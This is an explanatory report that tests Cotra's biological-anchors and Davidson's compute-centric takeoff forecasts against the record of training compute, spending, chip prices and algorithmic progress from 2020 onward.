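# Testing compute-based AI forecasts against what happened from 2020 to 2025

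## What did the compute-based models claim, and how can they be tested?

Compute-based forecasts estimate when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will arrive. They combine a guess at how much computation it would take to train an AI with a chosen level of ability and a projection of when somebody will be able to pay for that much. Training adjusts a neural network's internal numbers over many examples or attempts until the network does a task well. Larger networks and longer training take more computation, which forecasters count in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations on a computer.

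*AI Futures Model* (2025), which updates a more recent forecasting model, traces compute-based forecasting to Hans Moravec. In 1988 he used the brain's rate of computation to predict human-level AI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method around 2000, and each predicted the late 2020s. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thought such forecasts left out the large amount of computation needed to find a program that works like a human mind, which in machine learning means training it. Even a computer powerful enough to run such a program would not supply the program itself. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), estimated how much computation that search would take. In 2023 her colleague Tom Davidson built a larger model on top of hers.

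### Cotra's model

Cotra's forecast is about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. In a 2021 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, she said that transformative AI would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25. To make the target concrete, she imagined a single trained model that could cause growth on that scale if it were copied and used everywhere. Such a model could be worse than a human at some tasks and still qualify.

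The core of the report is one multiplication:

*effective compute in year Y = dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020*

The first two terms give training compute, the physical FLOP used to train one model. The third accounts for algorithmic progress. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation, so a FLOP used in 2025 achieves as much as several used in 2020. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, which puts runs from different years on one scale. In a hypothetical example, a developer spends $1 billion at 1e18 FLOP per dollar (1e18 is a 1 followed by 18 zeros), which buys 1e27 FLOP. If algorithms are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the run's effective compute is 1e28 FLOP.

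Cotra compared this rising quantity with a compute requirement, the effective compute that training transformative AI would take. Her forecast for any year is the probability that affordable effective compute exceeds the requirement by then. The difficulty is that nobody knows the requirement. Cotra guessed at it from six quantities in biology, her biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The evolution anchor is the computation of all our ancestors' nervous systems since the first animals with neurons. For the genome anchor, she assumed a model with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the other three, she assumed a model that does about ten times as much computation per second as the brain, and extrapolated from existing systems how much feedback it would need in training. These three differ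 only in effective horizon length, which is how much subjective time the model must process to get one useful unit of feedback. This is seconds for the short-horizon anchor, months or more for the long-horizon anchor, and somewhere in between for the medium-horizon anchor.

The resulting range for the compute requirement spans about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Cotra weighted the anchors by judgement. She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors because either would require machine learning to work quite differently from how it has worked so far, and she assigned a 10% probability to the requirement exceeding even evolution's total compute. She told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about these weights.

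The headline forecast was a median of about 2050, though summaries quote slightly different years. *AI Futures Model* gives 2050, and Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* gives 2052. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives about 2055, with a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and roughly 80% by 2100. These differences in the median don't affect a comparison with the record.

The forecast year is when the training run becomes affordable, which may not be when anyone builds the AI. Cotra used the first date as a proxy for the second and gave reasons it could be too late or too early. Several specialised systems might together transform the economy before anyone can pay for the single large one, or the money might be available before the training data and environments are. She expected the proxy to be too early for dates in the next few years and too late for dates more than 50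 years out.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that, by her own account, Cotra spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on chip prices, algorithmic progress and willingness to spend, the three parts that can be checked against a yearly record. Checking the report five years on therefore mainly tests the parts she spent less time on.

### Davidson's model

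In Cotra's model, hardware and algorithms improve along steady exponential curves, regardless of how AI affects the economy. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) kept her method for setting the compute requirement but replaced those curves with an economic simulation, the Full Takeoff Model.

In the simulation, cumulative research spending drives progress. Davidson estimated from historical data that each doubling of cumulative spending on software research yields roughly 1.25 doublings of algorithmic efficiency, and each doubling for hardware research yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. If cumulative software spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by 25 × 1.25, or about 31%, and doubles every 2.2 years. Under a constant budget, progress keeps slowing because each year's spending increases the cumulative total by a smaller fraction.

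In Davidson's model, AI also takes over a growing share of the research. He tied the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform to the effective compute of the largest training run so far, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He illustrated the benefit with a simplified example. Suppose AI takes over half the tasks in some activity. People can move to the other half, which doubles output. If AI labour on the automated half then becomes practically unlimited, output can rise by up to another factor of four before the tasks people still do prevent further growth. In AI research, automation speeds up progress, which increases effective compute and leads to more automation.

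Finally, the model assumes that investment speeds up once AI can automate 6% of tasks, when the economy "wakes up". Until then, money flows into the field at its existing pace. Afterwards, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it hits a cap, and the labour and capital in hardware research grow by about 17% a year, up from about 4%.

Davidson did all this to estimate the speed of takeoff, which Cotra had not asked about. He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they tried. "Automate" means that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Neither definition requires anyone to have deployed the system. Other writers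 use "takeoff" for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

Davidson's best guess for the gap in effective compute between those two points was four orders of magnitude, from 1e32 to 1e36 FLOP, with anything from one to eight plausible. The evidence for this is loose, as he acknowledged. The language model GPT-3 took about 300 times the training compute of its predecessor GPT-2, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cover the gap. The relation between brain size and IQ in humans suggests about two orders of magnitude.

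Dividing the gap by the speed gives the length of takeoff. With human investment alone, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years to cross. Bottlenecks in the full simulation lengthen this to about twelve years, and AI's own contribution to research then shortens it to about five. Allowing for uncertainty in all the parameters brings the median down to three. For a fixed requirement, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because AI starts to help with the research at a lower level of effective compute.

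Davidson based the requirement of 1e36 FLOP on Cotra's median of 1e35 for transformative AI. He explains in the full *Takeoff speeds report* that he added one order of magnitude because performing every cognitive task is harder than transforming the economy. The report gives the requirement for 2020 algorithms, while *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the model's website, gives it for 2022 algorithms. Davidson assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubles every two and a half years, so the two versions differ by less than a factor of two.

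Sources also give two dates for full automation, about 2040 and 2043, and both are correct reports of different calculations. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, from the research organisation that programmed the simulation, describes a "playground", which runs the model once on whatever settings the visitor picks, and a Monte Carlo analysis, which summarises 10,000 runs with randomly drawn settings. The median of the 10,000 is 2043. The earlier date is the playground's single run on Davidson's best guesses. His own table of best-guess results has 2044, but it seems to leave out one effect that he treats separately: developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting the finished model compute for longer on each problem. He put that effect at about five years, which probably accounts for the playground's 2040. (A further page, *Description of the Full Takeoff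 Model*, has a median of 2045, perhaps from another version of the simulation.)

### What a fair test has to keep apart

A backtest compares a model's earlier forecasts with what later happened. The headline dates of these two models are too far ahead for that, so a backtest has to check the growth of each input and the abilities that a given amount of effective compute was supposed to bring. It can use only the years after each forecast was made, which means all of 2020 to 2025 for Cotra's report and a shorter period for Davidson's. Davidson also excluded any random draw which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, so the simulation's match with the modest AI of the time when he built it isn't evidence for the model.

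A forecast can correctly predict a quantity in a given year and still get its growth rate wrong. In a hypothetical case, a forecaster in 2020 believes that the largest training run uses 100 units of compute and that this figure will double every year, when it is actually about 3 units and quadruples every year. The forecast for 2025 is then 3,200 units, close to the true figure of about 3,100.

| Year | Forecast (units) | Actual (units) |
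|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 3.125 |
| 2025 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 2030 | 102,400 | 3,276,800 |

The forecast matches the actual level in 2025, so a check of that level alone would not reveal its error. Five years later it is too low by a factor of 32. If transformative AI needed 3,276,800 units of compute, the forecast would date it to 2035, but the actual trend reaches that amount in 2030. Getting the rate right but starting ten times too low is a milder mistake. On the fourfold trend, such a forecast stays ten times too low and delays every date by about 20 months. The growth rate therefore matters most for models that extrapolate over decades. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later look back at the report, finds that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the yearly growth of effective compute.

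Inputs and outputs also need to be scored separately. Effective compute is a product, so an underestimate of spending and an overestimate of chip performance can cancel out, and an accurate total is then little evidence that either estimate was right. Even a perfect forecast of effective compute would not test the compute requirement, which is an estimate of how much compute a given level of ability needs. Ability is harder to score than compute. Davidson measures it as the share of cognitive tasks that AI could automate, and he concedes that quantities of this sort are mostly not straightforward to measure. A test of outputs therefore needs a stand-in, such as benchmark results or revenue, and has to justify the link between the stand-in and the share of tasks.

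Forecast growth rates should be tested only against the years they were meant to cover. Cotra had spending on the largest training run growing by only 3% a year after it reached around $200 billion, so that rate shouldn't be compared with growth from 2020 to 2025. Davidson's faster investment rates likewise begin at wake-up, which comes in 2036 in the median of his 10,000 simulation runs. An early investment boom could therefore mean either that he set the ordinary growth rate too low or that wake-up arrived more than a decade ahead of schedule. These explanations lead to different forecasts from the same data, because raising the ordinary growth rate changes one number, while moving wake-up earlier brings forward the whole accelerated phase of the simulation.

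Cotra and Davidson both published probability distributions, and the medians that people quote are single points in them. Davidson's runs gave a 10% chance of full automation before the end of 2029 and more than a 10% chance that it would not happen by 2100. Hardly any arrival date could refute a spread that wide, and there will be only one date to test it against. The median year is 2038 for 20% automation and 2043 for 100%, yet the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years rather than five, because each median is calculated separately across the runs. Defenders of Cotra's method have relied on the width of its distribution. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* states this position in its title, and on that reading the test is whether the range contained the outcome.

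This check can reveal some errors in the input ranges. Davidson gave each parameter a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, and for nearly all parameters he sampled at random only between the conservative and aggressive values. If an observed growth rate lies beyond the aggressive value, none of the 10,000 runs allowed for it.

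## Did spending, chip prices and training compute follow the forecasts?

Cotra assumed that a developer would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025 and that this spending would then double about every two years. She estimated that a dollar bought 1e17 FLOP of computation in 2020 and that the amount a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. This estimate assumes a utilisation of one third, meaning that chips average one third of their maximum speed, because chips in a large run spend part of the time waiting for data or for one another.

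In Cotra's forecast, the compute a dollar buys would have doubled twice by 2025, to 4e17 FLOP, so $1 billion would buy 4e26 FLOP. The largest known training run of 2025 produced Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5e26 FLOP, so her forecast was only 20% too low. GPT-3, which came out as Cotra was finishing her draft, took about 3e23 FLOP, so the record rose more than 1,600-fold in five years.

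Davidson set growth rates instead of a level for a given year. In the starting settings of his simulation, the share of world output spent on AI chips grows by 19% a year, the share of those chips used for the largest run grows by about 55%, and world output grows by 3%. Together these make spending on the largest run grow 1.9x a year. Hardware research, which grows slowly before wake-up, raises FLOP per dollar by about a fifth a year, so training compute grows roughly 2.3x a year. This growth slows around 2029, when the largest run reaches the simulation's cap of 10% of the world's AI chips. From then until wake-up, the run's compute grows by only about 25% a year, not counting slow gains in hardware.

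The table compares these figures with the outcomes. Most of the observed growth rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated on 5 November. The rate for run length comes from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024). The compute figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*, by Bhatia (2026). Cotra's growth rates up to 2025 depend on where her spending path starts. The table starts it at GPT-3, which would have cost about $3 million at her 2020 price.

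| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Source and date of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run, 2025 | Cotra: $1 billion | about $490 million (Grok 4) | Epoch AI, for July 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar, 2025 | Cotra: 4e17 | about 1e18 (Grok 4) | calculated from Epoch AI's estimates |
| Utilisation | Cotra: 33% | about 57% (Grok 4) | calculated from Epoch AI's estimates |
| Largest run, 2025 | Cotra: 4e26 FLOP | about 5e26 FLOP (Grok 4) | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
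| Largest run, 2026 | Cotra: 7.5e26 FLOP | nearly 1e27 FLOP (GPT-6 Astra) | Bhatia, October 2026 |
| Yearly growth in cost of the largest runs | Cotra: 3.2x to 2025, then 1.4x; Davidson: 1.9x | 3.5x | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Yearly growth in FLOP per dollar | Cotra: 1.3x; Davidson: about 1.2x | 1.5x since 2023 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Yearly growth in training compute | Cotra: 4.2x to 2025, then 1.9x; Davidson: about 2.3x | 5x since 2020 | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
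| Yearly growth in run length | no separate forecast | about 1.2x | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 |

### Two errors that cancelled

Cotra's forecast of training compute for 2025 was more accurate than her forecasts of spending and compute per dollar, because the errors in those two mostly cancelled out. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a rental price of about $2 an hour, that would cost $490 million, and a second estimate based on depreciation and electricity gives the same figure. This is about half the spending she forecast. Grok 4's training used 5e26 FLOP, or roughly 1e18 FLOP per dollar, which is 2.5 times her forecast. Combining the two gives about 1.25 times the training compute she forecast.

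The sizes of the two errors are less certain, because Epoch had to work from xAI's often vague public statements. Its estimates of compute and chip-hours together imply that the H100s averaged 57% of their maximum speed at the usual 16-bit precision, which seems high. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume 15% to 35% for ordinary training on similar chips. They assume less for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts, and Grok 4 had a lot of it. If the chips averaged one third of their maximum speed, 5e26 FLOP would have taken about 420 million chip-hours and cost around $840 million, or 6e17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's spending forecast would then have been nearly right, and the forecast of FLOP per dollar would have been too low by a factor of 1.5. The errors would still be in opposite directions,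 but small enough that the cancellation would hardly matter.

Scott Alexander takes a similar view in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concluding that Cotra and Davidson were both pretty close on spending and price. That is fair for Cotra's 2025 levels, but Alexander compares growth rates, and these don't all cover the same years. He explains his units with the example of spending that grows 1.4x a year, the rate Cotra assumed from 2025 onwards, but her path up to 2025 needs 3.2x. The observed rates come from John Crox, who re-ran Davidson's model using Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of what AI companies will do over the next few years. Crox has physical compute growing 3.6x a year, below the range of 4x to 6x that Epoch AI gives for growth since 2020.

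Alexander says the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, including 30% a year from algorithmic progress, which leaves about 2.8x for physical compute. Cotra's own figures give 4.2x before 2025 and 1.9x afterwards, so 2.8x matches neither period. The verdict on Davidson's spending forecast looks too generous. Over three years, his rate of 1.9x a year multiplies spending by seven, while the observed rate of 3.5x multiplies it by 43.

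Alexander adds that both forecasters ignored the length of training runs. That depends on whether spending means buying chips or renting them. If developers buy chips, running them for twice as long yields twice the compute at no extra cost, so a forecast needs a separate term for run length. Cotra used hourly rents, so her spending figures already include it. Run length still matters for extrapolation, because longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. It expects runs to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029), because a developer considering a longer run usually does better to start later, with better chips and algorithms. After that, developers could keep up the overall pace of growth only by using more chips at once.

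### Cotra's 2022 correction

Two years after the report, Cotra decided that her 2020 estimate of computation per dollar had been too low by a factor of 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or nearly ten. She had based it on Nvidia's V100 chip, just before Nvidia released the A100, which did about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar. She had also used the public rental price of about $1 an hour, and she now thought that large companies paid about 2.5 times less. Finally, utilisation had improved from a third to perhaps a half. She kept the doubling time of 2.5 years, which she believed had roughly held.

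Correcting the price made a good forecast considerably worse. At the corrected price, a dollar buys 9.4e17 FLOP in 2020 and 3.75e18 in 2025. With her $1 billion run, the corrected model forecasts 3.75e27 FLOP for 2025, which is 7.5 times Grok 4. With the $490 million that Grok 4 actually cost, it would forecast 1.8e27 FLOP, still almost four times too high.

The figures for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, support the same conclusion. Cottier and colleagues put its training cost at $40 million, counting electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run. With Bhatia's figure of 2.1e25 FLOP, that is about 5e17 FLOP per dollar. Estimates based on cloud rental prices are about twice as high on average, which would lower the result to 2.6e17. Cotra's original curve gives 2e17 for mid-2022 and her corrected curve gives 1.9e18, so the corrected curve was too high by a factor of between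 four and seven in the year she made the correction.

Cotra's revised forecast in effect counted the A100's improvement twice. A V100 can do 1.25e14 FLOP per second and rented for about $1 an hour in 2020. An H100 can do 9.9e14 and rented for about $2 an hour in 2025. That is about four times as much computing per dollar over five years, which matches the two doublings in Cotra's original forecast. The A100's improvement was part of that fourfold gain, but she moved it into the 2020 starting value and still expected two more doublings. The bulk discount doesn't appear in the later data either, since Epoch's depreciation method, which doesn't use rental prices, gives the same cost for Grok 4 as renting does.

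Her point about utilisation has held up better, if Epoch's chip-hours for Grok 4 are right. An improvement from 33% to 57% is a factor of 1.7. The rest of the gap between her 4e17 FLOP per dollar and the observed 1e18 is mostly due to rounding. She started from 1e17, but a V100 at $1 an hour and one-third utilisation delivers 1.5e17.

Chip prices also improve in jumps, so any comparison over a short period depends on the dates chosen. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Grok 4 was trained on H100s, which are from the generation before Blackwell. A model trained on Blackwell chips would probably make Cotra's original price forecast look more pessimistic than Grok 4 does.

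### What a run costs

All of these comparisons use one definition of "cost", and other common definitions give very different figures. Cottier and colleagues amortise the hardware, which means they charge a training run only for the value its chips lose during the run. They assume that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year because newer chips do more per dollar, so a three-month run uses up less than 8% of the hardware's value. GPT-4 can therefore cost $40 million to train on hardware that cost an estimated $800 million to buy.

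Neither figure includes work beyond the final training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run alone, once experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning are included. For the four models they studied in detail, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total development cost, including employee equity.

A company's total compute budget is larger than the cost of any single training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $400 million, more than ten times the $35 million that superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) had expected the most expensive run of 2024 to cost. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion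 for serving users and roughly $2 billion for research. Epoch inferred the research figure from a reported $1 billion that OpenAI had spread over several years, and the totals rely on projections for the last quarter.

Cotra's $1 billion was somewhat too high for 2025 when measured by rent for the final run, which is the measure that matches her forecast because she took her price from hourly rents. It was far too low as an estimate of what the hardware cost to buy. According to Epoch AI, the second phase alone of Colossus, the Memphis data centre where xAI trained Grok 4, took nearly $10 billion of hardware.

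Growth rates depend less on how cost is measured than on which models are included. Cottier and colleagues found that amortised cost had grown 2.4x a year since 2016, while cost based on either cloud rents or purchase prices had grown 2.5x. Their estimate rises to about 3x when they leave out models trained on Google's own chips, whose prices they had to estimate, and Epoch's dashboard now gives 3.5x. With training compute growing 5x a year, cost growth of 3.5x implies that FLOP per dollar improves 1.4x a year, close to the 1.5x that Epoch measures from chip sales.

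### Where the rest of the compute went

GPT-4.5 took about 6% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. The final runs for all the models OpenAI released in the following months came to about 10% of its research and development compute. For comparison, Denain and Wu used stock-market filings to work out the share at two much smaller Chinese developers. It was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest of the money went to small-scale experiments, synthetic data and training models that the companies never released. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often.

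OpenAI could have paid for a much larger training run than the largest one of 2024. At Grok 4's price per FLOP, $7 billion would have bought about 7e27 FLOP. Cotra forecast how much a developer would be willing to spend on a single run, but developers with much larger budgets preferred to spread their compute across many smaller uses.

One reason is that developers found cheaper ways to improve a model than making the largest training run larger. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and continues with post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that post-training methods introduced since then allow a developer to cut pretraining about tenfold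 without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training with the new methods produce a model as good as $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training did with the old ones.

OpenAI used these methods on a smaller model, GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, such as coding, with less training compute. It was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. The same article reports that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, while the compute used in the largest runs grew 5x a year. Some of the largest runs, like the one for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not produce a clearly better model. A correct forecast of the largest run would therefore have been a poor guide to the best available AI during these years.

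A shortage of chips also played a part. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that a 1e27 FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most models. A developer would have to divert them from experiments and paying customers for months. On this account, large pretraining runs had only paused until companies could build more data centres.

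The savings from post-training are also hard to repeat. When post-training accounts for 1% of training compute, a developer can increase it tenfold with little effect on the total. Once it uses about as much compute as pretraining, any further increase raises the total substantially. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports that xAI used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Epoch expected such growth to last not much more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 1e27 FLOP, more than GPT-4.5, as Epoch had predicted.

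Deciding what to count as training compute has also become harder. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and scoring its answers, which is the same kind of computing as serving users. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones, and Epoch asks whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the small one's total. Cotra's forecast doesn't settle this, because in 2020 nearly all the compute used to train a language model went into pretraining.

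### Older forecasts and the record to late 2026

Cotra's forecast looks even better next to what others expected. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months since 2012, or growing 11.5x a year. If this had continued from GPT-3, the largest run of 2025 would have used about 6e28 FLOP, more than 100 times as much as Grok 4, and cost about $60 billion. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) argued in 2022 that growth must soon slow because money, chips and electricity could not keep up.

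CSET was right that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. Growth slowed from 11.5x a year to 5x, which is still faster than any rate in Cotra's or Davidson's starting assumptions. Predicting a slowdown is of limited use to a forecaster without an estimate of the new rate, because five years of growth at 5x a year produces almost 50 times as much compute as growth at Davidson's 2.3x.

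Epoch AI has since made a similar argument, estimating that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to invest and using the new compute. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, but building a very large data centre takes two or three years, and building a new chip factory takes four or five. Investors also want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next. OpenAI's spending on compute grew 2.2x in the year to mid-2025. At that pace a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push this to about 2035. Training runs could still grow 5x a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of their chips.

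Spending has not slowed so far. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, put growth in compute spending at 3x a year for OpenAI and 4x for Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Chip supply gives more support to the argument. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about 6x in 2023 and has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training run kept growing 5x a year while supply grew 2.5x, that run's share of new chips would have to double every year.

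The largest known training run has fallen behind the trend of 5x growth a year. At that rate, the record would have risen from 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 in July 2025 to more than 3e27 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out. GPT-6 Astra used nearly 1e27. Developers disclose little about their runs, so there may be a larger one that nobody outside has estimated. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, enough to complete a run of about 4e27 FLOP in three months at one-third utilisation.

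Cotra's original forecast is still close to the known record. For 2026, she assumed a $1.4 billion training run at 5.3e17 FLOP per dollar, or 7.5e26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra exceeded that by about a third, probably for less money, since even at Grok 4's price per FLOP it would have cost just under $1 billion. Measured by the cost of renting the chips, the $1 billion run that Cotra expected in 2025 had perhaps still not happened by late 2026. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues extrapolated from GPT-4 and expected such a run by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs of close to $1 billion in 2024 and of up to $10 billion within the following two years.

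Cotra's forecast is that training compute will grow only 1.9x a year from here on. Growth from Grok 4 to GPT-6 Astra was close to that rate. This may have been a lull while developers built data centres and shifted compute to post-training, or it may have been the start of the slowdown that Epoch predicts. The answer will depend on how much of the new hardware developers use for single training runs.

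## How far off was the forecast of algorithmic progress?

Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress was much further off than her forecast of training compute, the other component of effective compute. Her training compute forecast for 2025 was only 20% below the estimate for Grok 4. For algorithmic progress, she assumed that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. Most later estimates put the halving time below nine months, although their error bars are very wide.

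### Where the numbers came from

Cotra's main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by the OpenAI researchers Hernandez and Brown. They measured how much compute newer networks needed to match AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. They trained each network until its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs in a standard test called ImageNet. In 2019, EfficientNet-b0 reached this accuracy with 44 times fewer FLOP than AlexNet, mostly because it needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images. The compute needed had therefore halved every 16 months, which is progress of about 1.7x a year.

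The factor of 44 depends on details of the training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and the gain would have been 30x if its developers had stopped there. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the newer networks' learning-rate schedules, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. If the gain had been four times smaller, the halving time would have been two years.

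Cotra also cited a benchmark of optimisation problems on which commercial software had halved its solving time every 13 months for 21 years. Another source was Grace's 2013 survey of six fields, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano read as showing halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra thought such figures would overstate progress towards transformative AI. Researchers can work directly on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark, but nobody has trained a transformative model, so the compute needed to train one can fall only as a by-product of other work. Reducing it might also take separate advances in vision, language and motor control.

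Cotra used her judgement to lengthen the halving time to two years for the medium-horizon, long-horizon and evolution anchors, three for the short-horizon and genome anchors, and three and a half for the lifetime anchor. She also capped the total improvement by 2100, with caps ranging from 100x for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors to 100,000x for the evolution anchor. The caps were lower for anchors with low compute requirements because these seemed to leave less room for savings. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* estimates that the adjustment made the halving times about 1.7 times as long. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main input, and she expected many readers to want to change it.

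Other forecasters also expected slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Hadshar reports on a 2022 tournament that asked superforecasters how fast training efficiency on ImageNet would improve. Their median answers for 2024 and 2030 imply that the compute needed for training would halve every 1.6 years. They had no need to allow for a harder task, since the question was about ImageNet itself.

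In Davidson's simulation, software improves even more slowly at the start. Research input grows by about 19% a year in the starting settings. He assumes 1.25 doublings of efficiency per doubling of cumulative input, so efficiency grows by a factor of 1.19^1.25, or about 1.24, in a year. That gives a halving time of 3.2 years, somewhat longer than the two and a half years he used to convert his compute requirement. He also lowered his estimate of progress because he thought benchmarks overstate it.

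### A miss of nearly two orders of magnitude

The estimate that most people now set against these forecasts comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and their scores at predicting text from standard collections. They began with a known formula for a model's prediction error:

*error = E + A / N^α + B / D^β*

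N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. Ho and colleagues let "effective" N and D grow exponentially with a model's publication date, so that a 2023 model behaves like a larger 2012 model trained on more data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up to the growth rate of effective compute. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is equivalent to effective compute growing 2.7x per year (1.8x to 6.4x), which people usually round to 3x.

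The forecast's halving time of two and a half years yields a 4x gain over five years, while progress of 3x a year yields 243x, so the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. Some of this gap comes from rounding the annual rate up to 3x. The unrounded rate gives a gain of 141x, which makes the forecast too low by a factor of 35. At 3x a year, Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP was equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, while Cotra's inputs imply 1.6e27 FLOP for 2025. An error of that size moves a predicted date by years, and almost none of it comes from physical compute.

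The caps on algorithmic progress were also too low. Cotra capped total improvement through 2100 at 100x for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors. At 3x a year, algorithms improve that much in a little over four years, so they had reached the cap by 2025.

Davidson's forecast is more recent, so its error has had less time to grow. Over three years, his starting rate gives 1.9x algorithmic progress, while the observed rate gives 27x, which is 14 times as much.

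### What the estimates measure

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly. They measure how much capability has grown, subtract what the growth in training compute should have contributed, and attribute the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity, as the growth in output that the growth in inputs doesn't explain. Any mistake about a model's compute, its capability or the relation between them therefore affects the estimate.

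The data are also thin. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found estimates whose error bars together range from 1.1x to 300x a year. The interval for his own 3x estimate widened to between 1.5x and 64x after the data were updated. The 2024 paper also assumed that all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false and could bias the result in either direction, perhaps making the measured growth rate as much as nine times too high.

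A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and plot the least compute that anyone has needed to reach it, but it can give very wrong estimates when there are few data points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Applying the method to these two models alone gives a fivefold gain in algorithmic efficiency in a month, which compounds to more than 200 million-fold in a year.

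Estimates of algorithmic progress roughly agree, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that are close together: the 2024 result from Ho and colleagues, a guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, and a figure of about 3x from a paper on the price of using AI. The first is about the compute needed to train a model to predict text, and the last is based on how quickly open models have become cheaper to run. The two could easily have fallen at different rates.

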